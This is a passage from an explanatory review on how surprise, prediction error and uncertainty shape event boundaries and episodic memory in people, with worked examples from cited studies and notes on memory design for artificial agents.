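3. While the event continues, the predictions mostly succeed and the model stays the same. When the activity changes, prediction error rises.
4. Once the error passes a threshold, the brain resets the model and attention turns outward, to the surroundings. The person perceives a boundary.
5. The brain builds a new model, and prediction error falls again.

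For example, someone who serves coffee to a guest expects the guest to reach for the cup. Once the guest has taken it, the model behind that expectation has nothing more to predict, and the host needs another.

Events also contain smaller events. Making tea includes opening a cupboard, taking out a cup and filling the kettle. So when researchers ask people to watch a film and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins, they specify whether they want the largest units or the smallest.

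In this theory, surprise determines where a record starts and stops, much as it does in EM-LLM, but not whether the record is stored. Surprise can even impair memory. Quent and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned associations between scenes and money. They remembered associations worse when a trial with a large reward prediction error fell between the associated items. A surprise may therefore strengthen memory for the surprising item but weaken the link between what came before and after it.

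### Being unsure and being wrong

Baldwin and Kosie proposed in 2021 that people also use prediction uncertainty to find boundaries between events. Uncertainty is available earlier than prediction error, which exists only after the outcome. Someone who notices that they no longer know what comes next can start looking for clues while the old event is still finishing.

Prediction error and uncertainty usually rise together, because people are wrong more often when they are unsure. *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale* (Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues, 2024) illustrates uncertainty with Sarah, who watches a friend make an unfamiliar iced latte and can't tell whether the espresso goes in before or after the milk. If she guesses before and is right, she was uncertain but made no error. She would be certain and wrong if she had watched him make this drink a hundred times and he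 suddenly poured the espresso down the sink.

Nguyen and colleagues measure uncertainty by making a neural network predict the same moment 32 times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. If the predictions scatter widely, the network is unsure. Here is the calculation with four predictions of a single number, taking their average as the network's best guess:

| Four predictions | Best guess | Uncertainty (variance) | Outcome | Prediction error |
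|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 6.67 | 5 | 0 |
| 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 5 | 0.007 | 9 | 4 |

A gate on uncertainty would open in the first case only, and a gate on error in the second case only.

### A model that watches people make breakfast

To find out whether error or uncertainty better matches the event boundaries people perceive, Nguyen and colleagues needed natural activity in which the two don't always rise together. They used more than 25 hours of film of five actors making breakfast, exercising, cleaning a room, or washing and grooming themselves. They trained the model on 18 hours of it, showing each recording once, and tested it on another 3 hours and 39 minutes.

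The model holds a library of small neural networks, one for each kind of event it has learned. It receives each scene as 30 numbers that summarise the actor's movements and the objects nearby. One network is active at a time and predicts the scene a third of a second ahead. At certain moments the model compares how well all the networks predict the current scene. It then keeps the active network, restarts it, switches to another or creates a new one. A switch counts as an event boundary.

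One version of the model made this comparison at every step, another only when prediction error was unusually high for the active network, and a third only when uncertainty was. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted each version to produce about as many boundaries as people did when marking the smallest meaningful units, but they did not give the model the locations of people's boundaries.

Agreement with people was 0.46 for the uncertainty version, 0.44 for the version that compared constantly and 0.32 for the error version. Nguyen and colleagues describe this level as almost halfway between chance and the agreement among people. The uncertainty version also grouped the actions into kinds, such as washing a face or flossing, in a more human-like way than the other two. Better prediction can't explain the uncertainty version's advantage over the error version, because the two predicted new recordings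 about equally well. The advantage also remained when the researchers gave both versions the same settings for how readily they switched and created networks.

This is good evidence for uncertainty as a signal to look for a new event, but every version also used error, because whatever opened the gate, the model then chose a network by comparing the errors of all of them. In the uncertainty version, therefore, high uncertainty alone doesn't start a new event; another network must also predict the scene better than the current one.

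The comparison may also have put prediction error at a disadvantage. The model's prediction error includes random movements of an actor's hand, however well the model has learned the activity. Its uncertainty covers only what it hasn't learned, because Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the amount of random variation was the same everywhere. An error gate that allowed for ordinary noise, as surprisal does when the width of the forecast varies, might have matched people better.

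The versions also differed in how their boundaries were spaced. Successive boundaries were less than a second apart 15% of the time in the uncertainty version and 36% of the time in the version that compared constantly. In both, the model switched several times in quick succession before settling, which did not happen in the error version. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the brain may also switch several times quickly before it settles on a new event, but nobody has tested this yet.

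### Two kinds of boundary in the brain

Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, then looked for both signals in brain scans. The scans came from 45 people who watched four silent films from the same corpus, each about ten minutes long. Thirty other people had already marked the event boundaries in each film, and the error and uncertainty versions of the model each supplied another set of boundaries.

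When the researchers used both sets together to predict the human boundaries, each explained some variation that the other did not. Uncertainty was again the stronger predictor (t = 14.32, against 5.14 for error). Together they explained about 20% of the variation in where people placed boundaries. The most any model could explain is about 36%, because people's judgements are not fully reliable. So the 2024 result does not mean that people ignore error.

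For the brain scans, Nguyen and colleagues divided the cortex into 400 regions and measured how much the pattern of activity within each one changed from moment to moment. A large change suggests that the region is replacing one representation with another, while a small change suggests that it has settled. These were the main results:

| Time | Around boundaries marked by people | Around error boundaries | Around uncertainty boundaries |
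|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9 s before | Shifts at the front of the temporal lobe and above the eyes | Shifts in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex | Shifts in temporal and prefrontal areas |
| 4.5 s before | Larger shifts in parietal areas | Shifts in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobe | Widespread shifts, strongest in areas that direct attention to the surroundings |
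| 11.8 s after | Patterns settle across the whole brain | Patterns settle widely, most of all in the prefrontal cortex | Patterns settle only in part of the medial prefrontal cortex |

Some regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex, responded to both kinds of boundary but with different timing. The results fit the idea that uncertainty sets off a search for information, whereas an error leads to a new model that stays in place. They don't prove it, because the study's estimates of error and uncertainty came from an artificial model that only partly matches people.

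The early shifts are harder to interpret. If brain activity shifted only after a prediction error, it shouldn't shift twelve seconds before a boundary. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that areas representing the broad situation update first and then influence those that handle details. One reviewer, in comments published with *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, was not satisfied with this explanation. The average event lasted 21.4 seconds, and the analysis covered about 20 seconds on either side of each boundary. A moment 11.9 seconds before one boundary is therefore, on average, 9.5 seconds after the previous one, so the early shift could partly be a response to the previous boundary. People also press the button slightly after they notice a change, which makes brain activity look earlier than it is.

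### Which kind of error

Error may look weak in these studies because of how researchers measure it. In *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening*, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark event boundaries while listening to three stories. They calculated surprisal and Bayesian surprise from the predictions of the language model GPT-2. Bayesian surprise rose briefly at the boundaries listeners marked, but surprisal did not.

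The difference makes sense if a boundary is a change in the listener's model of the situation. An unusual surname has high surprisal but may not change what the listener expects from the rest of the scene. "The next morning" is an ordinary phrase, but it changes what the listener expects about the place, the people and the activity.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that prediction error does control segmentation and that researchers must choose the right definition of it. The definition also matters for the 2024 comparison, in which the error gate used the distance between the predicted and observed scenes. That measure is closer to surprisal than to Bayesian surprise. A gate based on Bayesian surprise might have performed as well as the uncertainty gate, but Nguyen and colleagues did not include one.

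*Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing* measured surprise in basketball games by how much each play should change viewers' belief about which team will win. Surprising plays tended to coincide with the event boundaries viewers perceived when the plays went against the current belief, for example when the likely loser suddenly pulled ahead. Viewers also remembered surprising plays better.

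The preprint *Predictions Shape Event-Based Episodic Memory Organization* connects error and uncertainty to later memory. Its first two experiments, like the brain study, linked the boundaries listeners perceived in stories to both signals. In a third experiment, people remembered events better and connected them more closely with what followed when the boundary came at a moment of high error. That connection was weaker when the boundary came at a moment of high uncertainty.

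This seems to contradict the experiment with scenes and money, in which large errors weakened links, but the difference in materials may explain the conflict. A twist in a story usually depends on what happened earlier, so listeners have to connect the two to understand it. With an unexpected payment, people have no reason to connect one scene with the next. If this explanation is right, an error separates events only when nothing in their content connects them.

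### Boundaries that people see coming

Some boundaries are fully predictable, like the transitions in a triple jump. In the contextual stability account, memory divides where one stable context gives way to another, so the account can explain these boundaries without prediction error.

Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025) tested the two explanations against each other in *Prediction error is out of context*. People judged a series of pictures by a rule, such as whether the object was bigger than a shoebox. In some blocks, a single picture from another category, with its own rule, interrupted the series before the old rule returned. In other blocks, the new category and rule lasted for several pictures. Both changes violate an expectation, but only the lasting one creates a new stable context.

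To detect a boundary in memory, the researchers later showed people two pictures and asked which had come first. The number of pictures between the two was always the same. People usually find the order harder to judge when a boundary separates the pictures.

| Experiment | Type of change | Correct order, same event (%) | Correct order, different events (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
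| 1 (40 people) | Single interruption | 68 | 64 | 4 |
| 2 (40 people) | Lasting change | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| 3 (53 people) | Single interruption | 64 | 57 | 7 |
| | Lasting change | 73 | 60 | 13 |
| 4 (70 people) | Lasting change, with countdown | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| | Lasting change, no countdown | 67 | 56 | 11 |

In Experiment 3, people also judged how far apart the two pictures had been. A lasting change made pictures on either side of it seem further apart, while a single interruption made no difference.

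Experiment 4 is the most serious problem for Event Segmentation Theory. People saw a counter showing how many pictures remained before the next change, so the change should have caused little prediction error. The boundary in memory was as strong as without the counter, and the data favoured no difference by about 7 to 1. The result is also a problem for the uncertainty account, which Güler and colleagues did not set out to test. Each block had only two categories, so people who saw the counter reach its end knew that a change was coming and what it would be.

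The experiment has weaknesses. Without the counter, changes still came every five to seven pictures, so people could partly predict them. The counter may also have acted as a marker itself, since a countdown that ends and restarts divides a series even if nothing else does. Defenders of the theory can add that error had some effect, because single interruptions impaired memory for order in Experiment 3. Güler and colleagues accept that surprise improves memory in other ways and that a strong shock, such as a threat, might create a boundary by itself. Their results show that a boundary in memory doesn't need a large prediction error, but don't rule out error as one of several causes.

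*Prediction error and event segmentation in episodic memory* (Nolden, Turan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review co-written by two of the same researchers, examines how far the two processes share mechanisms such as attention and working memory. The question remains open because most natural event boundaries combine a change of context with a failed prediction.

### Memory for the boundary and for what came before

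Some of the evidence that experiences are stored at event boundaries comes from tests of memory for the boundary itself. Zogaj, Bader and Mecklinger (2026), in *How the brain segments experience*, played short spoken stories to 40 people. In a typical story, a character goes to a library and borrows books. In the next sentence, the character starts either reading, which continues the event, or shopping, which begins a new one. Participants took a recognition test after each set of 17 or 18 stories.

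People remembered the word that began a new event slightly better than the word that continued the old one (50 versus 47 points, after correcting for false alarms). The advantage came entirely from high-confidence answers.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity at the scalp and measured the N400, a negative wave that is larger when a word is hard to fit into its context. The N400 was larger for words that began a new event than for words that continued one. Among the words that began an event, it was larger for those people later remembered (−2.47 microvolts on average) than for those they forgot (−1.44). Words that continued an event showed no such difference between remembered and forgotten words.

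However, every word that began a new event was also unexpected, so the experiment can't show whether the boundary improved memory or any unexpected word would have. A third kind of story could separate these explanations by including an unexpected word that doesn't start a new activity. For example, a character could borrow a ladder from the library and then sit down to read.

The evidence about earlier words is mixed. The N400 at a boundary was larger when people later remembered both tested words from the preceding sentence than when they remembered neither. Zogaj and colleagues suggest that the boundary triggers a quick replay of the event that just ended. But if replay bound the event together, a boundary should have made people who remembered one of the earlier words more likely to remember the other, and it did not.

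*The limited reach of surprise* also found that a surprising action did not improve memory for the actions that led up to it. In an exploratory analysis, however, surprise weakened the tendency to remember earlier and later actions together, as an event boundary would. Yet people who were asked to mark boundaries did not place them at the surprising actions. Surprise may therefore weaken the links between actions in memory even when people don't perceive a new event.

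### Why the end of an event is a good time to store it

Brain scans of film viewers suggest that the hippocampus does much of its encoding when an event ends. Lu, Hasson and Norman (2022), in *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, used an artificial network to work out why that might be useful. The network follows the theory of complementary learning systems. Its simulated neocortex holds recent information in its current activity, and its simulated hippocampus stores snapshots of that activity, which the network can later retrieve to improve its predictions.

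The network's task resembles a visit to a coffee shop. The day determines which barista is on duty, the weather determines the barista's mood, and the customer's sleepiness determines which drink they have. The network sees these features in random order, so it must often predict the mood before it has seen the weather. Some past situations recur, and an old snapshot can then supply the missing information. In the full task, an event has 16 steps with four possible states at each, which allows more than four billion different events, far too many for the network to memorize.

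The network gets a reward for a correct prediction, a penalty for a wrong one, and zero for answering "don't know". If the penalty is four times the reward, predicting is better on average than answering "don't know" only when the network is right more than 80% of the time. A memory that makes the network confident in a wrong prediction is therefore worse than no memory.

The network later made better predictions when it stored snapshots at the end of events rather than in the middle. One reason is that a snapshot holds only the information the network has gathered so far. If each step reveals a new feature, a snapshot taken halfway through a 16-step event can contain at most eight features.

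Lu and colleagues trace the benefit of selective storage to a lower risk of retrieving irrelevant memories. A small example shows how an incomplete snapshot increases that risk. Suppose an old visit took place on a rainy weekday with a sleepy customer. The current visit also falls on a weekday, but the customer is alert, and the network hasn't yet seen that the weather is sunny:

| | Day | Weather | Customer |
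|---|---|---|---|
| Current visit so far | Weekday | Not yet seen | Alert |
| Old visit, stored at the end | Weekday | Rainy | Sleepy |
| Old visit, stored midway | Weekday | Rainy | Not yet seen |

The complete snapshot conflicts with the current visit, because the customer is sleepy in one and alert in the other, so the network can reject it. The incomplete snapshot matches the current visit on the day and doesn't conflict with it on anything. If the network retrieves the incomplete snapshot, it will expect rain and confidently predict a bad mood, but the barista is happy.

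The network also learned to retrieve memories mainly when it was uncertain about what came next. Lu and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2016) in which people watched an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in two halves. At the start of the second half, activity in the hippocampus and the neocortex was more closely linked in viewers who had seen the first half a day earlier and so had gaps to fill. Uncertainty might therefore be the better signal for when to retrieve memories, whichever signal turns out to be better for when to store them.

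In this task, the advantage of storing a snapshot at the end of an event depends on the situation staying the same throughout, so that waiting never makes the snapshot out of date, and on the network's ability to carry early information forward. In a long or changing event, an agent that waits may have lost the early information by the time it stores anything.

### The surprising moment, the event before it or the event after it

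A write gate that opens when the commuter meets the sheep could save the sight of the sheep, the drive that led up to it, or the delay that begins there. The robot and the subjective-timescale agent save the surprising moment. This captures the detail that general knowledge can't supply, but it may leave out the causes and consequences. It also comes from the start of a new event, when the agent knows least about it. If Lu and colleagues are right, such a record is easy to confuse with others.

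Saving the drive would preserve the agent's most complete model, but the drive was ordinary, and there is only weak evidence that surprise strengthens memory for what came before it. Saving the delay makes more sense if the surprise matters for what follows, but the agent has to wait until the delay ends. A sensible compromise is to mark the sheep at once, keep the new event in a temporary buffer, and write the whole record at the next boundary. An agent that might lose power before then should save a provisional copy first.

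The choice between error and uncertainty affects how easily an agent can save an event intact. An error gate detects the boundary only after the first observation of the new event arrives, so the agent must keep a copy of its state from the previous step, which the reset would otherwise erase. An uncertainty gate can warn the agent while the old model is still in use. But uncertainty can also rise in the middle of an event, as it does for Sarah and the iced latte, and the agent would then store an incomplete, misleading snapshot. The bursts of boundaries in the 2024 model would also fill the store with near-duplicates unless the agent enforced a minimum gap.

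None of these rules determines which events to keep. The films averaged one boundary every 21.4 seconds, and at that rate a person awake for 16 hours would go through about 2,700 events a day. That is far fewer than 173,000 steps of a third of a second, but most of the events would still be as forgettable as an ordinary drive. An agent with limited space therefore needs a second rule that scores each finished event. If the rule adds up surprise over the whole event, dull events will score highly if they are long. Scoring each event by its most surprising moment avoids this, and the agent would keep the drive to work only from the day of the sheep.

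## Does a surprise create a new memory or change an old one?

A driver sees a roadworks sign on the left side of the street and, a few days later, sees it on the right. The change is surprising only because the driver remembers where the sign was. Pronoza, Liedtke and colleagues (2025), in *Competition Between Memory Updating and Differentiation Emerges from Intrinsic Network Dynamics*, use this example to introduce two possible results. The brain could alter the old memory, so that the driver later remembers only a sign on the right, which researchers call updating. Or it could keep the old memory and store a second one, which they call differentiation or separation.

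We can't easily tell from people's reports whether a surprise created a new memory or changed an old one. A driver who remembers the sign on the right may have lost the older memory, or may have both memories and have retrieved the newer one. Recalling the old version later would show that it survived, but a driver who fails to recall it might only need a better reminder.

### Interrupted videos

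In *Prediction errors disrupt hippocampal representations and update episodic memories*, Sinclair, Manalili and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of people watching story videos they already knew. Some videos ran to the end, while others stopped just before the expected ending.

After an expected ending, more activity in the hippocampus predicted that a memory would stay as it was, but after an interruption, it predicted that the memory would change. The pattern of activity within the hippocampus became steadier as each story unfolded. Interruptions disrupted this pattern, and larger disruptions predicted more updating. The link between hippocampal activity and later memory also depended on the basal forebrain, which supplies the hippocampus with acetylcholine, a chemical involved in attention.

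This makes mismatch responses harder to interpret. A strong hippocampal response to a surprise may accompany a change to an old memory, even if it may look like the storing of a new one. An experiment that tests memory only for the surprising item would miss that change.

Neuroscience News' *An Element of Surprise Is the Recipe for Creating False Memories*, a press release from Duke University, presents surprise as a source of false memories. But an interruption doesn't supply a wrong ending, so any false details must come from elsewhere, such as another video or the viewer's imagination. *False Memories for Ending of Events* proposes that when a video stops abruptly, people imagine what happened next and store that too. A week later, they have trouble telling the imagined ending from the real one. In this account, false memories come from competition between two records, and the original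 may be intact. The explanation fits Sinclair's viewers less well, because they had already seen the real endings. It also doesn't explain why people choose the wrong record so often.

Surprise can also affect memory for order. In *Contextual prediction errors reorganize naturalistic episodic memories in time*, people watched a film that violated their predictions. Their memory for the order of the older, wrongly predicted sequences became weaker, while memory for the newer sequences became stronger. Here too, the newer memories may compete with the older ones rather than alter them.

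### Rooms with changed furniture

To store a separate memory, the brain has to attend to what is there instead of filling in the scene from memory. Bein, Duncan and Davachi (2020), in *Mnemonic prediction errors bias hippocampal states*, looked for this switch. They use the term "mnemonic prediction error" for a failed prediction that comes from a specific memory.

Participants learned the furniture and layout of 30 named rooms until they knew them well. In the scanner, they read a room's name, recalled the room, and then saw a picture of it with zero to four changes. The analysis included 19 people.

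When the picture contained changes, activity in hippocampal area CA1 became more closely linked to activity in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies sensory input, and less closely linked to activity in CA3, which supplies stored memories. In 16 of the 19 people, the link with the entorhinal cortex was stronger for changed rooms than for unchanged ones. In 18, the link with CA3 tended to weaken as the number of changes grew. These effects appeared only in the left hemisphere. They suggest that the hippocampus shifts from retrieving the old room towards encoding the new one. This shift would help the brain either to store a separate memory or to correct the old one, and the experiment did not test which happened.

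*Predictions transform memories* (Bein, Gasser and colleagues, 2023), a later review, covers both expected and unexpected events. Expected events tend to merge with existing knowledge, which makes it easier to remember which things occurred together but also produces errors. For example, after studying a list of related words, people often "remember" a related word that was not on it.

Unexpected events can cause memories to be integrated or separated, and sometimes both at once. In an experiment by Schlichting and colleagues, people learned that object A went with object B, then saw B with a new object, C. Afterwards, the activity patterns for A and C were more distinct in the posterior hippocampus but more alike in the anterior hippocampus, provided that people had learned the first pair thoroughly before seeing the second. So the brain may keep a record of each event while also linking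 them. However, similar activity patterns don't prove that two memories have merged, because seeing C may just remind people of A.

The review discusses several influences on the outcome, but the evidence for them is unsettled. One theory predicts that strong recall of an old memory leads to integration and moderate recall to separation, but experiments with failed predictions have mostly found that stronger recall goes with more separation in the hippocampus. Researchers also disagree about what happens when a familiar place has one odd feature, such as a pillowcase in a kitchen. Some expect the brain to separate this event from its memories of kitchens, and others expect it to integrate them. Goals may matter too. Someone who visits a small airport without restaurants has good reason to store it as an exception and keep expecting restaurants at other airports.

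### Inferring what caused the surprise

*The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) offers a mathematical theory of when a surprise changes an old memory and when it creates a new one. It proposes that a learner attributes what it observes to latent causes, which are hidden states of the world. The learner updates an old memory if the cause linked to it probably produced the new event, and starts a new memory if a new cause is more likely.

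The theory concerns conditioning. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone brings a shock, and the tone now sounds without one. The model handles this trial in four steps:

1. Each known cause gets credit for every earlier trial it explained. The credit is 1 divided by the time since that trial, so recent causes have an advantage. A possible new cause gets a fixed credit, $\alpha$.
2. The model compares how well each cause predicts what happened, and combines this with the credit by Bayes' rule. The result is $q$, the probability that the old cause was at work.
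3. It changes the old association between tone and shock, $w$, in proportion to both $q$ and the prediction error.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to three times if there is a pause before the next trial. Gershman and colleagues describe this as rumination.

For one old cause and one possible new one, steps 2 and 3 are

$$q = \frac{P_{\text{old}}L_{\text{old}}}{P_{\text{old}}L_{\text{old}} + P_{\text{new}}L_{\text{new}}}, \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,q\,(r - w),$$

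where $P$ is a cause's share of the credit, $L$ is how probable it makes the outcome, $r$ is the actual shock and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The rat had three tone–shock pairings a day ago, which give the old cause a credit of 3. If $\alpha$ is 1/3, the old cause starts with 90% of the credit. A new cause starts with no association, so it predicts no shock. Let the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 and let $\eta$ be 0.5. The effect of one tone without a shock then depends on how strong a shock the rat expected, from 0 to 1:

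| Expected shock | Probability of the old cause | Change in the old association |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 55% | −0.16 |
| 1.0 | 3% | −0.02 |

An old memory changes most after a medium-sized prediction error, a range that Gershman and colleagues call a "sweet spot". A small error leaves little to correct. After a large one, the learner infers that something else is going on and stores the correction in a new memory.

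Rumination widens the gap between the effects of medium and large errors. With an expected shock of 0.6, three passes lower the association to 0.44, 0.27 and then 0.15, because each correction makes the old cause a better explanation of the missing shock and so allows a further correction. With an expected shock of 1.0, the association is still 0.94 after three passes.

Older memories are harder to change because their causes start with a lower probability. If the pairings happened 30 days ago, the old cause starts at 23% instead of 90%. With an expected shock of 0.6, its probability then drops to 4%, and the association falls by 0.01.

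### When an old fear returns

The theory's best support comes from extinction, in which an animal hears the tone repeatedly without shocks until it stops showing fear. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, this erases the old association. But the fear often returns after a delay, after a shock without the tone, or when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the fear. The old memory must therefore have survived alongside a newer memory of safety.

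Drug experiments also point to two memories. In one study, researchers gave fish a drug that blocks protein production. The fish lost their fear if they received the drug after a single reminder of the tone. After many reminders, the drug made them lose the memory of safety instead, and the fear came back. The theory explains this by assigning a single reminder to the old cause and a long series to a new one. However, these drugs affect cells in several other ways, so researchers disagree about what they do to memory.

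If large errors create new memories, smaller ones should be better at changing the old memory. Bein and colleagues report in their review that less fear returned when shocks became rarer gradually than when they stopped abruptly, as the theory predicts.

Monfils, Schiller and their colleagues played the tone once without a shock, waited between 10 minutes and an hour, and then began ordinary extinction training. The fear did not return, and in people the effect lasted at least a year. When the gap was six hours, the fear did return. This result is more puzzling because the reminder differs from any other extinction trial only in the pause that follows it. Gershman and colleagues argue that the pause leaves time for rumination, which weakens the old association enough for the learner to attribute the later trials to the old cause. Because recent causes have an advantage, too long a pause makes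 a new cause more likely again. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* describes another model, built on similar principles, that also produces a limited time window.

This part of the theory is less secure. Several teams could not reproduce the effect. Gershman and colleagues attribute one failure to a 29-day wait before the reminder and another to using a different room, but neither study varied the suspected factor. They also chose a maximum of three passes because it matched the data best. They propose testing the idea by keeping an animal busy during the pause, which should prevent rumination and let the fear return.

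### Conversations with a changed middle

The theory needs tests with events that people can recall, because a fear of a tone is not an episodic memory. In *The benefit of being wrong*, Boeltzig, Liedtke and colleagues (2025) tested the theory with short spoken dialogues. The analysis included 42 students, who heard 30 dialogues twice. Two days later they heard the dialogues again, but 24 of the dialogues now had a changed statement in the middle. The next day they heard the originals once more, and five days after that they took an unannounced memory test. Other people had rated the size of each change from 1 to 7.

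People recognised the changed statements best after small and large changes, and the fitted U-shaped curve was lowest at a difference rating of about 3.8. Recognition was probably good at the two ends for different reasons. After a small change, people could recognise the new statement because it resembled the old one, but they were worse at saying which session it came from. Each additional point of difference raised the odds of naming the correct session by about 93%. After large changes, people therefore seem to have had a separate memory linked to its own session.

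The results gave less support to the theory's prediction that medium errors alter old memories most. If they do, people should have recognised the original statements worst after medium changes, but the size of the change made no reliable difference. Overall, changes impaired recognition somewhat, with people recognising 83% of the original statements in changed dialogues and 88% in unchanged ones. The design may have hidden a larger effect, because hearing the originals again could have repaired the memories before the test.

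The researchers also used brain activity to estimate how strongly people were predicting the original statement. Stronger predictions were associated with better recognition of both versions. This fits the PIMMS claim that confident mistakes produce larger errors, and suggests that a large error can protect the old memory as well as strengthen the new one.

Pronoza and colleagues analysed the experiment with 42 students again, along with an earlier one in which people heard the originals three or five times. In both experiments, people's confidence that they had heard the changed version followed a U-shape. The result for the 42 students comes from the same data as before, so it doesn't independently confirm the original finding.

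In the recall test, people heard the unchanged beginning of a dialogue and completed it aloud, with more than one version allowed. They gave two versions in fewer than 20% of cases after the smallest changes and in more than 60% after the largest. Their first answer was usually closer to the original. Producing both versions is better evidence of two memories than recognising both. The low rate after small changes is harder to interpret, because people may see no reason to repeat a sentence with one word changed.

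### A network that makes no inference

Pronoza and colleagues explain these results without latent causes. They use a Hopfield network, in which every pair of units is connected and each unit is in one of two states. To store a pattern, the network strengthens the connections between units in the same state and weakens the others. To recall it, the network starts from part of the pattern, and each unit repeatedly updates its state based on its connections to the other units until nothing changes. Similar patterns interfere with each other because storing them strengthens and weakens mostly the same connections.

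An ordinary Hopfield network stores every pattern equally strongly. In this version, the network first retrieves the closest memory as its prediction. The prediction error $\Delta$ is 1 minus the size of the correlation between that memory and the new pattern. The network then stores the new pattern with strength

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \alpha_0 + \frac{1-\alpha_0}{1+e^{-r(\Delta-c)}}.$$

A repeated pattern gets a strength of about $\alpha_0$, and a very different one gets nearly 1. The constant $c$ sets the error at which the strength rises, and $r$ sets how suddenly it does so. (The symbols $\alpha$ and $r$ have different meanings here from those in the latent-cause model.)

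A simplified calculation with only two patterns shows where the U-shape comes from. If the original has a strength of 1, the network can hold the changed version separately only if its strength exceeds $1-\Delta$. Otherwise, the units on which the two versions differ switch back to the original. With $\alpha_0 = 0.05$, $c = 0.2$ and $r = 50$:

| Error $\Delta$ | Strength of the changed version | Strength needed | Version retrieved | Match with the changed version |
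|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.9 | Original | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.8 | Original | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.7 | Changed | 1.0 |

The model's confidence depends on how closely its input matches the memory it retrieves. After a small change, it retrieves the original, which matches closely. After a medium change, it still retrieves the original, but the match is worse. After a large change, it retrieves the changed version.

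The U-shape doesn't depend on weighting new patterns by their error. In the full simulation, the network stored 52 patterns and later variants of 28 of them. Storing them all with equal strength still produced a U-shape, but the network then remembered originals and variants equally well, whereas people remembered the originals better. Weighting by error reproduced this difference, so Pronoza and colleagues conclude that the brain may do something similar. However, people had heard the originals more often than the changed versions, which could account for part of the difference.

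Both models depend on similarity, but only the latent-cause model also represents elapsed time. In that model, the same change can alter an old memory or create a new one, depending on how much time has passed. Gershman and colleagues object that an earlier network of the same general kind as the Hopfield network also lacked a representation of time, so it could not explain why the pause after a reminder matters. An experiment could distinguish the two models by making the same changes to conversations after an hour, a day or a month.

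It also matters whether the same change is repeated. In *Same Same, But Different*, Jainta, Zahedi and Schubotz (2024) showed 37 people short stories acted out with toys. The next day, some stories returned eight times with the same object replaced, while others returned in four different altered versions, each shown twice. People later recalled the original objects less accurately after the repeated change, but not after the varied ones. They may have treated the consistent change as a lasting correction. A simpler explanation is that the varied versions replaced one object at a time, so each original object still appeared in some of them, while the object replaced in the repeated change never returned.

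### Overwriting a record or adding another

An agent's designer faces the same choice. Suppose a robot recorded on Monday that a golf cart was parked outside the library, and on Thursday finds it outside the gym. If the robot overwrites Monday's record, its store stays small and consistent, but the robot can no longer look up where the cart was on Monday or learn that the cart moves around. If it misidentified the building on Thursday, it has also replaced a correct record with a wrong one.

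Adding a record preserves the history but leaves the robot with two locations for the cart. A reset at an event boundary may keep the two episodes apart without showing which one applies now. Choosing the latest record works if the cart has a new parking place, but not if it was at the gym for only one afternoon. The latent-cause model averages the predictions of all its causes, weighted by their probability. This makes sense for predicting the strength of a shock, but averaging two parking places could send the robot to a spot between the library and the gym. The robot should go to the more probable place first and keep the other as an alternative.

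PreCoMem resolves some contradictions earlier, by lowering the confidence assigned to the old belief when it stores the new one. In a memory held in one matrix, like AURA's, adding a new entry can change what an old one returns.

The size of the error is a poor guide to which records are safe to merge. A new door code may differ from the old one by a single digit, but the old code no longer opens the door. People are most likely to confuse two versions when the difference is small, and an agent that merges similar records would do the same. An agent could instead store each change with its date and a link to the record it contradicts, then merge only records that would lead to the same action.

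## What a store of surprising events does to later learning

The events an agent stores also affect what it learns later, because it can use them to correct its model of the world. Researchers disagree about which events are best for this. Some say the agent should store surprises, because its model failed to predict them. Others say it should store a representative sample of its experience, because a model trained mostly on exceptions will predict them too often.

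### What a learner loses by keeping only summaries

*Episodic memory for continual model learning* (Nagy and Orbán, 2017) argues for storing surprising events because a good summary of the past may not be enough when a learner's model has the wrong form. If the form is right, the learner doesn't need records of single events. To estimate an average journey time, for example, it needs only the mean so far and the number of journeys.

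Suppose a commuter's journeys take about 20 minutes, or about 28 when a level crossing is closed. A learner that assumes a single cluster of times keeps only the mean. It therefore can't distinguish two journeys of 20 minutes and two of 28 from four journeys of 24, since both sets average 24 minutes.

The learner in Nagy and Orbán's simulation tries to get round this by generating imaginary past observations from its current model, adding the latest real one, and checking whether a more complex model would explain them better. But imaginary journeys from a one-cluster model form one cluster, so they favour that model, and a single real journey rarely outweighs them. The learner then updates the mean with the real journey, and the evidence is lost before the next slow journey.

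Fixing this takes little storage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds start at 10 to 1 against the two-cluster model because it is more complex, and each slow journey favours it by 4 to 1. One slow journey isn't enough to overcome the initial odds, but two bring them to 16 to 10 in its favour. The learner therefore needs to store one slow journey until another comes. If one journey in five is slow, the second slow one comes after 10 journeys on average. A learner that uses the same space to store only the most recent journey needs two slow journeys in a row, which takes 30 journeys on average.

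The simulation used 12 data points from two or three clusters, and the learner had to find the number of clusters. A selective learner stored a point if the Bayesian surprise about the clusters' centres exceeded a threshold. Over a thousand runs, selective learners with room for only one or two points found the right number more often than both the summary-only learner and a learner that filled its store without selection. When the data had three clusters, selective learners succeeded twice as often as the summary-only learner.

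*Episodic memory as a prerequisite for online updates of model structure* (Nagy and Orbán, 2016), an earlier and fuller version, justifies using Bayesian surprise with Itti and Baldi's point that improbable data may teach an observer nothing. The results did not depend much on the exact threshold, but extreme thresholds failed. With a very low threshold, the learner stores everything in order of arrival, and with a very high one, it stores almost nothing.

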